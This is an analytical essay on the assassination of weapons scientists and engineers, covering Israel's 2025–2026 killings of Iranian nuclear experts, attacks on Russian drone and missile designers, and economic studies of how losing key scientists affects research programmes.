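### How Israel chose its targets

Israeli agents had been sabotaging Iran's nuclear programme for years. According to To Vima's *Inside Operation Narnia*, a Wall Street Journal report, Israeli officials eventually decided that sabotage and occasional assassinations were not enough and that they would have to destroy both the programme and its "brain trust".

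The fullest account of the killings comes from a joint investigation by The Washington Post, the American documentary series Frontline and Bellingcat, which works from satellite images and other public evidence. In Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), an unnamed Israeli commander who helped plan the attack says Israel listed roughly 100 scientists, chose the most valuable and prepared to strike each of them, down to the right apartment. i24NEWS's *How Israel and U.S. combined secret strikes and diplomacy on Iran* puts the final number at about a dozen. The commander says Israel attacked only people it thought critical, because knowledge is "the core asset of any weaponization program".

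Outsiders cannot check his ranking. In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Iran's stock of near weapons-grade uranium was growing, but it had found no evidence of a systematic weapons programme. Most of the men Israel targeted had worked on the Amad Plan, the weapons project that Iran officially ended in 2003–2004. Their work on it is much better documented than what they were doing in 2025.

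### The strikes on apartment buildings

The strikes hit homes across Tehran in quick succession. One destroyed several floors of a block known as the Professors' Complex, where the physicist Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi lived. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below, told Frontline that his daughter, son-in-law and grandson died. Rasooli knew that Tehranchi was a physicist and ran a large university, but did not know that he was important to the government. The United States had sanctioned Tehranchi years earlier for his part in the Amad Plan.

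Less than two hours later, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the 2010 bombing, died. The Institute for Science and International Security says he died in Tehranchi's building, but Frontline, whose crew went there, describes a separate strike.

The Post and Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes. The Jerusalem Post, summarising their findings, writes that all 71 died, and that one strike killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Iran's government counted 276 civilians among 1,062 dead in the whole war, according to L'Orient Today's *Unprecedented operation*. If those figures are right and comparable, five strikes on scientists' homes caused about a quarter of the civilian deaths in Iran. The commander said Israel had done everything possible to limit such harm. But Israel, like Britain at Peenemünde, had chosen to attack men at night in their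 homes, where their families and neighbours were also present.

One man on the list, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, survived the first night. He headed the Shahid Karimi Group, a part of SPND that works on explosives, and the United States had imposed sanctions on him that May. A strike on his home in Tehran missed him and killed his 17-year-old son. On 24 June, the last day of the war, Iranian state television reported that another strike had killed Sedighi Saber in northern Iran. Israel had found him within eleven days, though he must have known it was looking for him. At least three of the four men whom a German newspaper had connected in 2012 with a test of a neutron initiator were now dead.

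### How many scientists died

Published totals of scientists killed in the June war range from nine to almost twenty, mainly because they cover different people. Frontline counted nine, all killed in the first strikes. The Israeli army listed eleven, including men it killed later, and Israel's ambassador to France spoke of at least fourteen.

The Institute for Science and International Security found eight more names in Iranian media, bringing the total to nineteen, but several of the eight are doubtful. One was the wife of a man on the army's list. Another was an AI researcher who may have died only because a building across from his home exploded. A third name, Ali Bekai Karimi, may be another spelling of Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, which is already on the army's list. The Institute found no evidence that any of the eight had worked for SPND or on the Amad Plan.

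In July 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Israel had killed 20 Iranian nuclear experts over the past year, according to CCTV's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026). That total appears to cover both wars. If it does, and if the army's list for the first war is complete, Israel claims to have killed about nine more experts in the second.

### What was different about 2025

Earlier attackers had killed one or two people at a time, often months or years apart, so the programme could promote a deputy and assign guards to everyone else before the next attack. In June 2025 Israel killed some of the likely replacements on the same night as the people they would have replaced.

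Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Amir Hossein Feghhi all taught nuclear engineering at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. Zolfaghari was dean of the faculty and Minouchehr a former dean. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that relied on unnamed government sources, described each as one of the few Iranians who could calculate the yield of a nuclear bomb. If Israel had killed only one, the other two could have done his work and trained a successor. Two of the explosives specialists on the list, Akbar Motalebizadeh and Saeed Borji, had also worked and published together.

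According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Israel also destroyed a copy of the Amad Plan's archive, which was in a basement, apparently at SPND's headquarters. In the 2003 meetings, Tehranchi had urged his colleagues to document everything they had done so far. Good records would have helped newcomers take over from him, so it made sense for Israel to attack both the records and the scientists who wrote them. Nobody outside Iran can say whether other copies exist.

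The earlier killings had left doubt about who was responsible, but this time Israel named the scientists it had killed and said it was responsible. This did it little diplomatic harm because it was already openly at war, and the publicity made its threats against other scientists more believable. Israel also offered informants rewards and safety, so anyone invited to join a secret project now had to worry that colleagues might inform on them, in addition to the danger of air strikes.

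### What the eleven men knew

The Institute for Science and International Security studied the careers of the eleven men on the army's list. All had worked for SPND or had ties to it, including six who were senior managers, and at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan. Most had more than one speciality, so the numbers below add up to more than eleven.

| Expertise | Men | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
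| Explosives, or setting them off at many points | 6 | Compressing the core of a bomb |
| Neutron initiators | 4 | Starting the chain reaction |
| Diagnostics | 4 | Measuring tests of components |
| Computer codes and simulation | at least 3 | Predicting how a bomb would behave |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 | Delivering a warhead |
| Foreign procurement | 2 | Buying equipment abroad |
| Gas centrifuges, theory only | 2 | Enriching uranium |
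| Submarine propulsion | 2 | Powering naval vessels |

Most of this expertise concerns the bomb itself. Only two of the men had worked on centrifuges, so the killings would do little to slow enrichment.

Some of the evidence is weak. The Institute credits Minouchehr with skills that could help simulate how the layers of a nuclear weapon collide, but its evidence is a study of how sheets of nylon and glass fibre withstand a blow. Many engineers can do such calculations, so the skill is easy to replace. The Amad Plan documents are much better evidence because they record several of the men at meetings about the weapon.

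The men's average age was 60. Zolfaghari, the oldest, was 69, and Feghhi was 46 or 47. An expert told the Post that Israel probably chose older men to destroy the group on which the field was built. The Post's reporters also heard that Iran had been pushing people to train in theoretical physics and nuclear work for a decade or more.

The victims' ages support both sides of the argument about what Iran lost. Many of the men would have retired within a few years, so Iran already had a reason to train successors, and ten of the eleven had university posts where they could do it. But anyone much under 45 in 2025 was too young to have worked on the Amad Plan. If Iran did not repeat its most sensitive tests after 2003, only the older men had done them, and they could hardly teach that experience in an ordinary university course. In that case, Israel may have sped up the partial "uninvention" that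 MacKenzie and Spinardi described, because the work had been halted for more than twenty years and Israel killed many of the people who remembered it.

### Could "hundreds" replace them?

Iranian officials responded that hundreds of scientists could replace those killed. Israel's planning gives this some support, since the commander's staff had listed roughly 100 scientists and chosen only about a dozen to kill. Both governments therefore seem to agree that Iran has many other nuclear scientists, but they disagree about whether those scientists can do the same work. Tehranchi's brother Amir told Frontline that other scientists and students still have the knowledge. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the replacements will have less information and expertise and face greater personal risks.

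Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organisation, went further and told Frontline that the killings had "zero impact", because the dead were university lecturers who did not work for him. SPND is separate from Eslami's organisation, so Iran could lose most of its senior weapons designers without his organisation losing anyone. His claim that none of the dead worked for him is also doubtful, since the Institute lists Feghhi as one of his organisation's deputy heads.

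Agahi agrees with the sceptics. She argues that killings may slow technical work but do not remove the system that trained the experts. She notes that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped fund civilian research jobs so that unemployed weapons scientists would not sell their skills abroad. That approach resembles the job offers that brought German engineers home from Egypt. It would be harder to use in Iran, where the scientists' employer still wants them, unless it were part of a settlement with the government.

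### The killings of 2026

The second war opened with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of his senior officials. The same wave killed Jabal Amelian, the chairman of SPND. About a month later, a strike on a building killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, who led SPND's research.

SPND lost at least six current or former senior managers in June 2025, but it had a chairman and a head of research when the next war began. Either Iran had filled the posts or these two had escaped the first attack. Having a head of research does not prove that the research was going well.

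The death of Mohammad Reza Kia, a much more junior man, suggests how far Israel had widened its range of targets. For their CNN report *Before winding down the war*, Salem and Shalev found little about him beyond a few research papers and his time as a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering at Amirkabir University of Technology from 2010 to 2017. His mother said that he died in an attack, and his town buried him as a martyr in late March. Nobody has published evidence of what he was working on in 2026 or shown that he was the intended target.

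An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets included scientists, libraries, archives, chemical laboratories "and also the ranks that could replace them". The source also spoke of striking every link in the chain, including steel plants that might help rebuild it. Israel was also bombing specific university departments. The leaders of the Amad Plan had involved universities in their work since reorganising it in 2003. In 2016 an institute that was probably a front for SPND signed an agreement with a branch of Islamic Azad University on joint research and recruiting postgraduates.

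In the earlier model, killing a leading expert removes a skill the programme has now, while killing students who might take over, or wrecking their departments, lengthens the time needed to replace that expert. Attacks on students and departments endanger far more people, most of whom will never work on a weapon. If Israel did mean to kill Kia, it had moved a long way within nine months towards the attacks on students that Pavel Podvig had worried about.

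Israel probably could not kill every potential recruit, since universities train new engineers every year. It could hope to frighten them away from the work, but nobody outside Iran has the enrolment or recruitment figures needed to tell whether it has.

### What the American timeline can show

In May 2026, Reuters reported US intelligence agencies' estimates of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Before June 2025, the agencies thought Iran could probably make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months. After the strikes, they raised the estimate to about nine months to a year. It had not changed two months into the 2026 war.

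| When | Estimated time to build a bomb |
|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | 3–6 months |
| After June 2025 | 9–12 months |
| May 2026 | 9–12 months |

These figures describe how fast Iran could build a bomb if it decided to. The agencies believe Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003. The anonymous sources described a broad consensus among agencies that sometimes disagree.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with the Israeli ambassador's claim of a setback of "quite a number of years". If he was right, either the American agencies were badly wrong or they gave the scientists' deaths very little weight.

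But the estimate cannot rule out that the killings delayed a bomb. Iran needs both enriched uranium and people who can build the weapon, so the date depends on whichever takes longer to obtain. The June strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, and much of the enriched uranium is probably in tunnels. Suppose Iran needs nine months to recover the uranium and enrich it further. The killings add no delay if new designers can learn the dead men's work in six months, but if they need two years, the true figure is longer than the American one. The story cites the assassinations as one reason Iran may be further from a bomb than the estimates suggest.

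The same reasoning applies to 2026. The sources said the estimate was unchanged partly because the American strikes mostly hit conventional forces, leaders and military industry. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, said that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all of its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. As long as that remains true, killing another research director may not change the estimate, even if it damages the research.

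### Albright and Grajewski on the lost skills

David Albright, a former weapons inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks the killings did damage that an estimate of the delay in months can miss. He told Reuters that they had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. "I think everyone agrees knowledge can't be bombed," he said, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed". A less experienced team might finish on time but build a weapon that fails, which could matter a good deal to a government with only enough uranium for about ten weapons. Because Albright leads the Institute, his view does not independently support its study, but his point about reliability is a good one.

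Nicole Grajewski, who studies Iran's programme at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that the uranium and the remaining knowledge would be enough for a simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. She thought that once the fighting ended, Iran could in theory rush to build a weapon "within one to two years", though it is unclear whether she meant the rush would begin or finish in that time.

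A gun-type bomb needs much more uranium than the implosion bomb the Amad Plan was designing, which uses explosives to compress a core, and it is harder to fit on a missile. But it requires far less of the expertise that Israel tried to eliminate by killing scientists. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima without first testing the design in a nuclear explosion. Six of the eleven men killed were experts in explosives or detonation, and Iran could manage without much of that expertise if it accepted a cruder weapon. Albright and Grajewski may therefore both be right, since the killings probably damaged Iran's chances of building a compact, reliable missile warhead more than its chances of building some kind of bomb.

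### Iranian attacks on Israeli science

Iran tried to retaliate by having an Israeli scientist killed. In October 2024, Israeli authorities said they had arrested an Israeli who had agreed to kill a scientist for an Iranian agent in return for $100,000. The plot failed, and Iran is not known to have assassinated any Israeli weapons scientist.

Iran did more damage with missiles, one of which hit the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, a leading Israeli research centre, on 15 June 2025, two days after the killings in Tehran. It killed nobody there but wrecked laboratories, including some that worked on cancer, and researchers lost samples that had taken years to collect. Most of the ruined work was in the life sciences, so the strike made little sense as an attempt to slow a weapons programme, but it showed Israeli scientists that a war over Iran's experts could reach their own laboratories.

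### The position in late 2026

A truce paused the fighting on 7 April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end the war. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran's pledge not to build a nuclear weapon would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

By November there was still almost no inspection. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss the return of inspectors while Donald Trump threatened further attacks. The IAEA had not been inside the bombed sites since June 2025 and had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. It could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and it did not know exactly where a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan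 was. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the agency's board meeting on 19 November.

Few people outside the American and Israeli governments think the programme is finished. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) quotes Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations as saying that "the capability is largely still there". Former intelligence and security officials also said in Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) that Iran still had advanced centrifuges and the expertise to rebuild. Iranian state media agree, though they have their own motives for doing so. Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026) argues that force cannot erase knowledge that institutions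 hold. None of these sources can say how many of Iran's weapons designers are still alive and working, because inspectors no longer ask such questions.

The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained to the IAEA about the reward and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Abbasi-Davani made a similar complaint in 2011 about the publication of scientists' names. After two wars in which Israel targeted scientists in their homes, Iran now has a stronger reason to hide its staff from inspectors.

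## Weapons engineers in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Israel tried to strip Iran of expertise by killing about a dozen men it considered critical. The Russian and Ukrainian arms industries are far too big for this to work, and many of their firms make similar drones. Still, attackers have killed or badly wounded several Russians who design or make weapons, and Western officials have accused Russia of plotting to kill the head of Germany's largest arms company. Nobody has published evidence that any of these attacks reduced the supply of weapons or delayed a new one.

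| Target | Work | What happened | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armin Papperger | Chief executive of Rheinmetall, Germany | Foiled plot, 2024 | Russia, widely reported |
| Mikhail Shatsky | Head of software at a missile guidance bureau | Killed, December 2024 | Ukraine, widely reported |
| Andrei Cherezov | Chief designer of the Ovod drones | Wounded, July 2026 | Ukraine, alleged by his company |
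| Vladimir Tkachuk | Founder of a drone manufacturer | Wounded, August 2026; his driver died | Unknown |

### The killing of Mikhail Shatsky

Shatsky was deputy general designer at the Mars design bureau in Moscow, which Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty describes as a maker of onboard guidance systems. He reportedly oversaw the modernisation of the Kh-59 and Kh-69 cruise missiles, according to *Ukraine's intelligence kills Russian engineer who was modernizing missiles, source claims* (Fornusek, 2024).

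On 12 December 2024 Ukrainian media reported that a gunman had killed a developer of Russia's Kh-69 cruise missiles near Kotelniki, just outside Moscow. They dated his death to 10 December, but Militarnyi's *DIU eliminates the developer of Kh-69 cruise missiles* matched it to local reports of a man shot in the same area on 11 December. The Russian police did not comment, and RFE/RL said that nobody had independently verified the reports.

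The evidence that Ukraine killed the software designer comes from unnamed people in its own services. Romanenko (2024), in *Russian Defence Ministry software designer involved in developing new drones was killed*, cited security sources who called the killing an operation by Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR. Fornusek's source in the armed forces said only that the HUR had probably organised it. At least two other Ukrainian outlets quoted sources in the armed forces, but all these outlets may have been talking to the same few people. Their anonymous accounts are still better evidence than an accusation from Moscow, although Ukraine also had something to gain from them, since they could frighten Russian engineers without Ukraine formally admitting a killing.

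A source in Bashynskyi's *In Moscow region the GRU eliminated a Russian designer* made that threat explicit by calling everyone involved in developing Russia's arms industry a "legitimate target", which is also a legal claim. The article also reported that colleagues saw Shatsky as the main advocate of putting artificial intelligence into Russian drones and other aircraft. That may be true, but people who want to justify a killing have a reason to make the victim sound important.

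Russia was already firing the missiles Shatsky had worked on, and it continued to fire them after he died. His death could therefore have slowed later versions more than existing ones, as Walter Thiel's did at Peenemünde. Shatsky's colleagues still had the guidance software and could read all of it, but they may have needed months to learn why he made certain choices or which changes would break something. How long this took at Mars depends on how much of the work Shatsky did himself, which is not publicly known.

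### Attacks on other Russian designers and drone makers

In April 2025, Russian and Ukrainian media reported that a car bomb in Bryansk had killed Yevgeny Rytikov, a designer of electronic warfare equipment. Public evidence does not establish who planted the bomb.

Two attacks on drone makers followed in the summer of 2026. On 29 July a gunman badly wounded Andrei Cherezov in Tula. Xinhua's *CEO of Russian key drone manufacturer injured in car explosion* (2026) identifies Cherezov as chief designer and developer of the Ovod drones. According to the Russian state news site Vesti, his company blamed Ukrainian terrorists, and he was still in a serious condition two weeks after the shooting.

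Less than a week after that shooting, on 4 August, a car explosion near Yekaterinburg badly wounded Vladimir Tkachuk and killed his driver. State media described Tkachuk's condition as grave, while his Telegram channel described it as stable. The authorities opened a murder investigation but had not publicly blamed anyone by the next day, according to The Moscow Times' *Yekaterinburg Drone Maker CEO Wounded in Car Explosion* (2026). Two such attacks within a week look like a campaign against drone makers, though two cases are weak evidence.

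Tkachuk seems to have been more an organiser than a designer. An Associated Press report, published by KSL as *Russian drone factory director badly injured in car explosion*, describes him as a small-scale entrepreneur who set up a team of engineers. The team developed the Upyr, a cheap, simple drone that troops liked because it resisted jamming, and Tkachuk organised its production. If the engineers stayed, the company kept its technical skill but may have lost the man who found its money and customers.

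The attacker may have targeted Tkachuk for his Telegram channel rather than for anything to do with drones. The channel supported the war and had more than 650,000 followers, and other pro-war bloggers have also been targets.

*Ukraine's unclaimed campaign inside Russia*, by Schrijver, lists at least 16 Russian officers, officials and pro-war figures targeted since 2022 in attacks that media reports link to Ukrainian intelligence. Ukraine has not formally claimed any of them. The list includes air force officers, General Staff officers, a military blogger and one cruise-missile designer. Engineers seem to be a small part of the campaign, although Schrijver does not present the list as complete and his summary mentions no drone makers. Ukraine had publicly named or charged several of the targets before the attacks, in some cases over strikes on civilians, so punishment may explain the choice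 of targets better than any plan to delay Russian weapons.

Russia also says it has stopped some attacks. In October 2026 its security service, the FSB, announced the arrest of a man in Tambov who it said had planned, on Ukraine's orders, to blow up the cars of a defence plant's employees, according to Sputnik's *Russia's FSB Detains Resident of Tambov Plotting Car Bombings on Ukraine's Instructions* (2026). Sputnik is state media, the accusation is unproven, and the "employees" may not have been scientists or engineers.

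### The strike on workers' housing at Alabuga

On 2 April 2024 a Ukrainian drone hit a dormitory in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. A factory in the zone builds Russia's version of the Shahed, the Iranian attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Regional officials reported at least a dozen people injured and no deaths.

The dormitory housed students and young workers, not weapons designers. Some were women from African countries recruited through a programme called Alabuga Start. The Associated Press later found that about 200 African women worked at the drone plant alongside Russian vocational students, some only 16. Some of the women said that recruiters had promised them a work-study programme and that they had not known they would be building drones.

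Ukrainian intelligence sources told reporters that the attack targeted the drone factory and seriously damaged it. No published evidence shows that Ukraine meant to hit the dormitory, whereas the engineers' housing estate at Peenemünde was one of Britain's planned aiming points. The drone may have missed the factory, or whoever chose the target may have mistaken the dormitory for part of it. Most of the people injured were workers a factory can replace quickly, so even a deliberate attack on them would have removed little expertise from the factory.

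The factory's output rose sharply that year. CNN, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reported that Alabuga made 2,738 drones in 2023, or about 230 a month, and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, or 640 a month. Ukraine has an interest in stressing the Russian threat, but these figures are more believable because they also conflict with its own sources' account of serious damage. The 2024 figure includes the three months before the strike, so production may have been briefly interrupted in April, but the total is too high for the strike to have caused a significant lasting setback.

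The figures also don't show whether fear made recruiting harder, because Alabuga could have lost some workers and still expanded by paying more or recruiting in more countries.

### Russian plots against arms makers

Papperger runs Rheinmetall, which supplies Ukraine with artillery shells and armoured vehicles. In July 2024 CNN reported that American and German authorities had earlier that year foiled a Russian plan to kill him. According to DW's *US, Germany foil Russia plan to kill German arms boss* (2024), CNN had five sources, including a senior German official, and The New York Times and Financial Times had their own sources. The Kremlin dismissed the reports.

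In January 2025 James Appathurai, a senior NATO official, confirmed the threat at the European Parliament. He described it as part of a Russian sabotage campaign and said "there were other plots as well", according to European Pravda's *NATO* (2025). His confirmation makes the attribution to Russia fairly strong, though the intelligence behind it is still secret.

Ukrainska Pravda's *NATO* (2025) reports that left-wing extremists claimed an arson attack on Papperger's garden house in April and accused him of profiting from arms sales. Without that claim, many people would probably have blamed Russia for the fire once the Russian plot against him became public.

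European Pravda's *Rheinmetall CEO* (2025) reports that Papperger, the company's chief executive, thought it "quite obvious" that Russia disliked Rheinmetall's role as the world's largest producer of large-calibre ammunition. But he does not design the shells, and the board could have replaced him. His death might have slowed negotiations over new plants or contracts, but it would hardly have stopped production at existing factories.

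Russia may have hoped to achieve more through fear of assassination than through the killings themselves. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Western intelligence services had warned the heads of European arms companies of growing efforts to kill them, according to Meduza's summary, *Russia is plotting to assassinate defense industry executives in Europe* (2026). The targets now included leaders of smaller firms, particularly makers of drones and drone parts. One intelligence official thought the main goal was still psychological, and that Russia wanted people "to think twice before doing business with Ukraine". Another source said many of the agents were amateurish and easy to thwart.

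Even amateurish plots can frighten people, and a small European supplier is a better target for intimidation than a Russian or Ukrainian one because it can usually find other customers and, like the German engineers in Egypt, can quit without betraying its own country. So far, companies have responded by giving their executives more protection, which costs money but keeps the deliveries going. No one, including the Financial Times' sources, has publicly identified a supplier that stopped selling to Ukraine because of the threats.

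Russia openly bombs drone factories in Ukraine, and those strikes can kill the engineers who work there. There is much less public evidence of attacks aimed at specific people. A Fox News report of August 2026, summarised by the Ukrainian site ForUA, said both countries were increasingly attacking the managers, engineers and key specialists of drone companies. This general claim does not confirm that Russia was responsible for the death of any particular Ukrainian developer.

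### Can one person matter in a large industry?

In an invented example, a hundred companies each make 1% of a country's drones, and an attacker kills the head of one of them. Without him, the company produces nothing for six months. The country loses 0.5% of a year's drones, or less if competitors take over the orders. To cut the year's output by 10%, the attacker would have to shut down twenty companies for six months and keep the other eighty from expanding.

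Drone companies differ in size and some are hard to replace, but new ones can grow quickly. Tkachuk started his in 2023, and by September 2024 he was showing its drones to Vladimir Putin. A government that loses such a firm can move its orders to a competitor or fund a new firm in far less time than it takes to train a nuclear weapons designer. Drone makers also copy each other, and both armies take apart the drones they capture, so a good idea soon spreads beyond the person who had it.

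Individuals might still matter because drone designers and the people who jam drones constantly adapt to one another, so an improvement that arrives two months late may already be obsolete. In terms of the earlier model, the programme has almost no slack. Even if replacing an expert takes only weeks, the army could need the expert's work now. The strongest case for killing a drone engineer is therefore that it delays one side's next improvement at a bad moment, such as a new way to resist jamming just before an offensive. To time an attack this way, an attacker would need to know who was about to solve which problem, and that competitors were not close to the same answer. None of the public reporting on Cherezov or Tkachuk suggests that their attackers knew this.

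Missile guidance is less open to competition than small drone production. A state bureau such as Mars works on particular missiles for years, and secrecy keeps other companies from learning its methods. If only a handful of people understood a system, losing Shatsky could have done much more damage than losing the head of a drone start-up. A large industry can also depend on a small supplier. If sixty of the hundred companies in the example bought the same radio from one workshop, and one engineer there knew how to adapt it to new jamming, that engineer would matter more than almost any chief executive.

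But an attacker who found such a workshop could also bomb it. In October 2026 Ukraine aimed many of its long-range strikes at plants involved in making ballistic missiles, as well as at oil refineries and military airfields, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in October* (2026). Strikes on factories can destroy machines that Russia struggles to replace under sanctions. Ukraine's choice of targets does not prove that it thinks killing engineers is useless, because launching long-range drones does not use up its agents in Russia. A killing may also take few enough resources to be worth attempting for a small or uncertain gain.

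Outsiders cannot measure how much the attacks helped Ukraine. Russia does not publish when it planned to finish its next guidance system or drone and when it actually did, or how many engineers resigned, moved to civilian work or turned down jobs after the attacks. Ukraine has not released any estimate of what Shatsky's death achieved.

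## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A single campaign cannot show how much an attack on scientists usually delays a programme, so it helps to look at many. Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected the largest set of cases. Their Georgia Tech article covers nearly 100 instances from 1944 to 2025, in which at least four countries attacked people working on nine national nuclear programmes. They think the United States and Israel carried out the most attacks, and that Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. Since 1950 the victims have most often worked for Egypt, Iraq or Iran.

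Captures and threats count as well as killings, so a German physicist detained by Allied troops in 1945 and an Iranian killed by a bomb in 2010 could each be one instance. In an earlier talk at the University of Notre Dame, Whitlark spoke of 48 killings. According to NDISC, the university's security research centre, she said 48 wasn't many if the strategy worked but was a lot if it didn't.

The dataset starts after the Peenemünde raid and covers only weapons of mass destruction, so it probably excludes Gerald Bull and the Russian drone makers. It lists Egypt as a nuclear programme, although the Germans there built rockets. Jordan's CV, on the Georgia Tech website, lists the study as work in progress. Until the two researchers publish their cases, others can't check how they classified doubtful deaths, or why they count more Iranian victims than the Institute for Science and International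 Security does.

They conclude that losing individual experts may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to end it, and that it could make the government want the weapon more.

### When states resort to killing

Tobey had reached much the same conclusion in 2012 from a handful of cases. He argued that a nuclear weapons programme needs hundreds of key people, and that a country with enough scientists to run one is very unlikely to have so few that losing several would stop it. He thought that if General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had died during the war, the army would very likely have found another hard-driving manager.

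According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Groves feared assassination as a form of sabotage and assigned protection to about half a dozen of the project's key scientists, including Enrico Fermi. They were a tiny share of the project's staff, but a few bodyguards cost little, so Groves need not have thought that the project would fail without these scientists.

Tobey argues that a government may kill scientists merely to delay an enemy's bomb if it believes the bomb could destroy the country. It sees the harm from doing nothing as infinite, so shaky intelligence and the prospect of an angry reaction no longer seem good reasons to hold back. He calls this the "existential imperative". An assassination is also easier to deny than an air strike, so the attacker may expect milder retaliation.

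In Tobey's view, a prudent state would consider killing scientists only if it had solid evidence of a covert weapons programme, if deterrence could not restrain the enemy, and if diplomacy had no credible chance. Attackers have often acted without such evidence. Isser Harel relied on Otto Joklik, whom Israel's defence establishment judged a charlatan. Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf discussed kidnapping Heisenberg in 1942. Half a century later, Bethe said the idea may have made some sense at the time but "made no sense" by 1944, when the Allies knew that little was going on in Germany. The OSS still sent Moe Berg to Zurich in December 1944. Thomas Powers, whom Tobey quotes, wrote that strange things can seem reasonable to "men who know only enough to fear the worst".

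An attacker that knows little about a programme will also find it hard to choose a victim. Tobey points out that seniority is a poor guide to importance, because engineers may matter more than scientists in a mature programme, and the technicians who run the machinery may matter most. Even people who know a scientist personally can misjudge his importance. Several physicists on the American project had studied with Heisenberg and still overestimated his role. Every killing also gives the survivors a reason to keep their work more secret, so the attacker may know even less when it chooses its next victim.

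### Why attacked programmes are a biased sample

The effect of assassinations is hard to measure by comparing programmes that lost scientists to assassins with programmes that did not, because states attack the programmes they fear most, and those tend to be the ones that were making progress.

Suppose one country would have a bomb in three years and another in ten. A frightened neighbour kills scientists only in the first, which delays its bomb by a year. The first country then gets its bomb after four years and the second after ten. Someone who knew only those dates might conclude that killing scientists speeds up a bomb by six years, when the killings had delayed it by one.

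Observers can also overestimate the effect of the killings, because attackers seldom rely on killing alone. Iran faced sanctions and a computer worm while its scientists were being killed, and Egypt ran out of foreign currency. Observers can mistake delays caused by these other pressures for effects of the killings.

Attackers also prefer people they can reach, in countries that cannot retaliate too severely. Egypt, Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their scientists came under attack. Russia has thousands of them, but Ukraine was already at war with Russia when Mikhail Shatsky died. The record therefore offers little guidance on what would happen if a state killed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons designers in peacetime.

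### Research groups that lost people for other reasons

Economists partly avoid this problem by studying scientists who died or lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going. They compare the colleagues left behind with similar people who lost no colleagues.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities in Germany, where the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933 and Allied bombs later damaged university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the loss persisted in the long run. The dismissal of star scientists did the most damage. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment cut a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered.

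This is the best evidence from outside weapons work that losing experts hurts more than losing buildings, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that universities in the 1930s needed far cheaper equipment than most modern laboratories do. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output. Equipment, like experts, can therefore be hard to replace, as the Germans found when saboteurs attacked their heavy water. The second is that the dismissed scientists lost their posts rather than their lives. Some of the refugees helped build the American bomb, so Germany's enemies gained much of the expertise it had lost.

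*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines how a leading scientist's death affects the output of coauthors. The economists picked 112 scientists from a group of more than 10,000 eminent American life scientists. All 112 had died suddenly, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. Each had worked with an average of 47 coauthors at medical schools. The economists matched these coauthors with similar scientists whose own eminent collaborators had not died, then compared how much both groups published before and after the death. The output of the dead scientists' coauthors, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Across 47 coauthors, that loss roughly equals the output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the dead scientist's own work.

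Close and recent collaborators lost only slightly more than other coauthors, and the difference could have been chance. They should have lost much more if the main harm had been the loss of the star's work on joint projects. The fall was sharper for coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's and for coauthors of the most heavily cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas they could not replace. A programme that is copying a known design, as the Soviet Union did after 1945, needs fewer new ideas and should suffer less from such a loss.

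The death of a star scientist can also help a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* examined 452 life scientists who died early. Their collaborators then published far less in the affected subfields, but other scientists published 8.6% more, and an unusually large share of the new articles became highly cited. Perhaps the stars had discouraged people with other approaches from entering their fields. Heisenberg may have been a similar case, if Jeremy Bernstein was right that he was a weak engineer.

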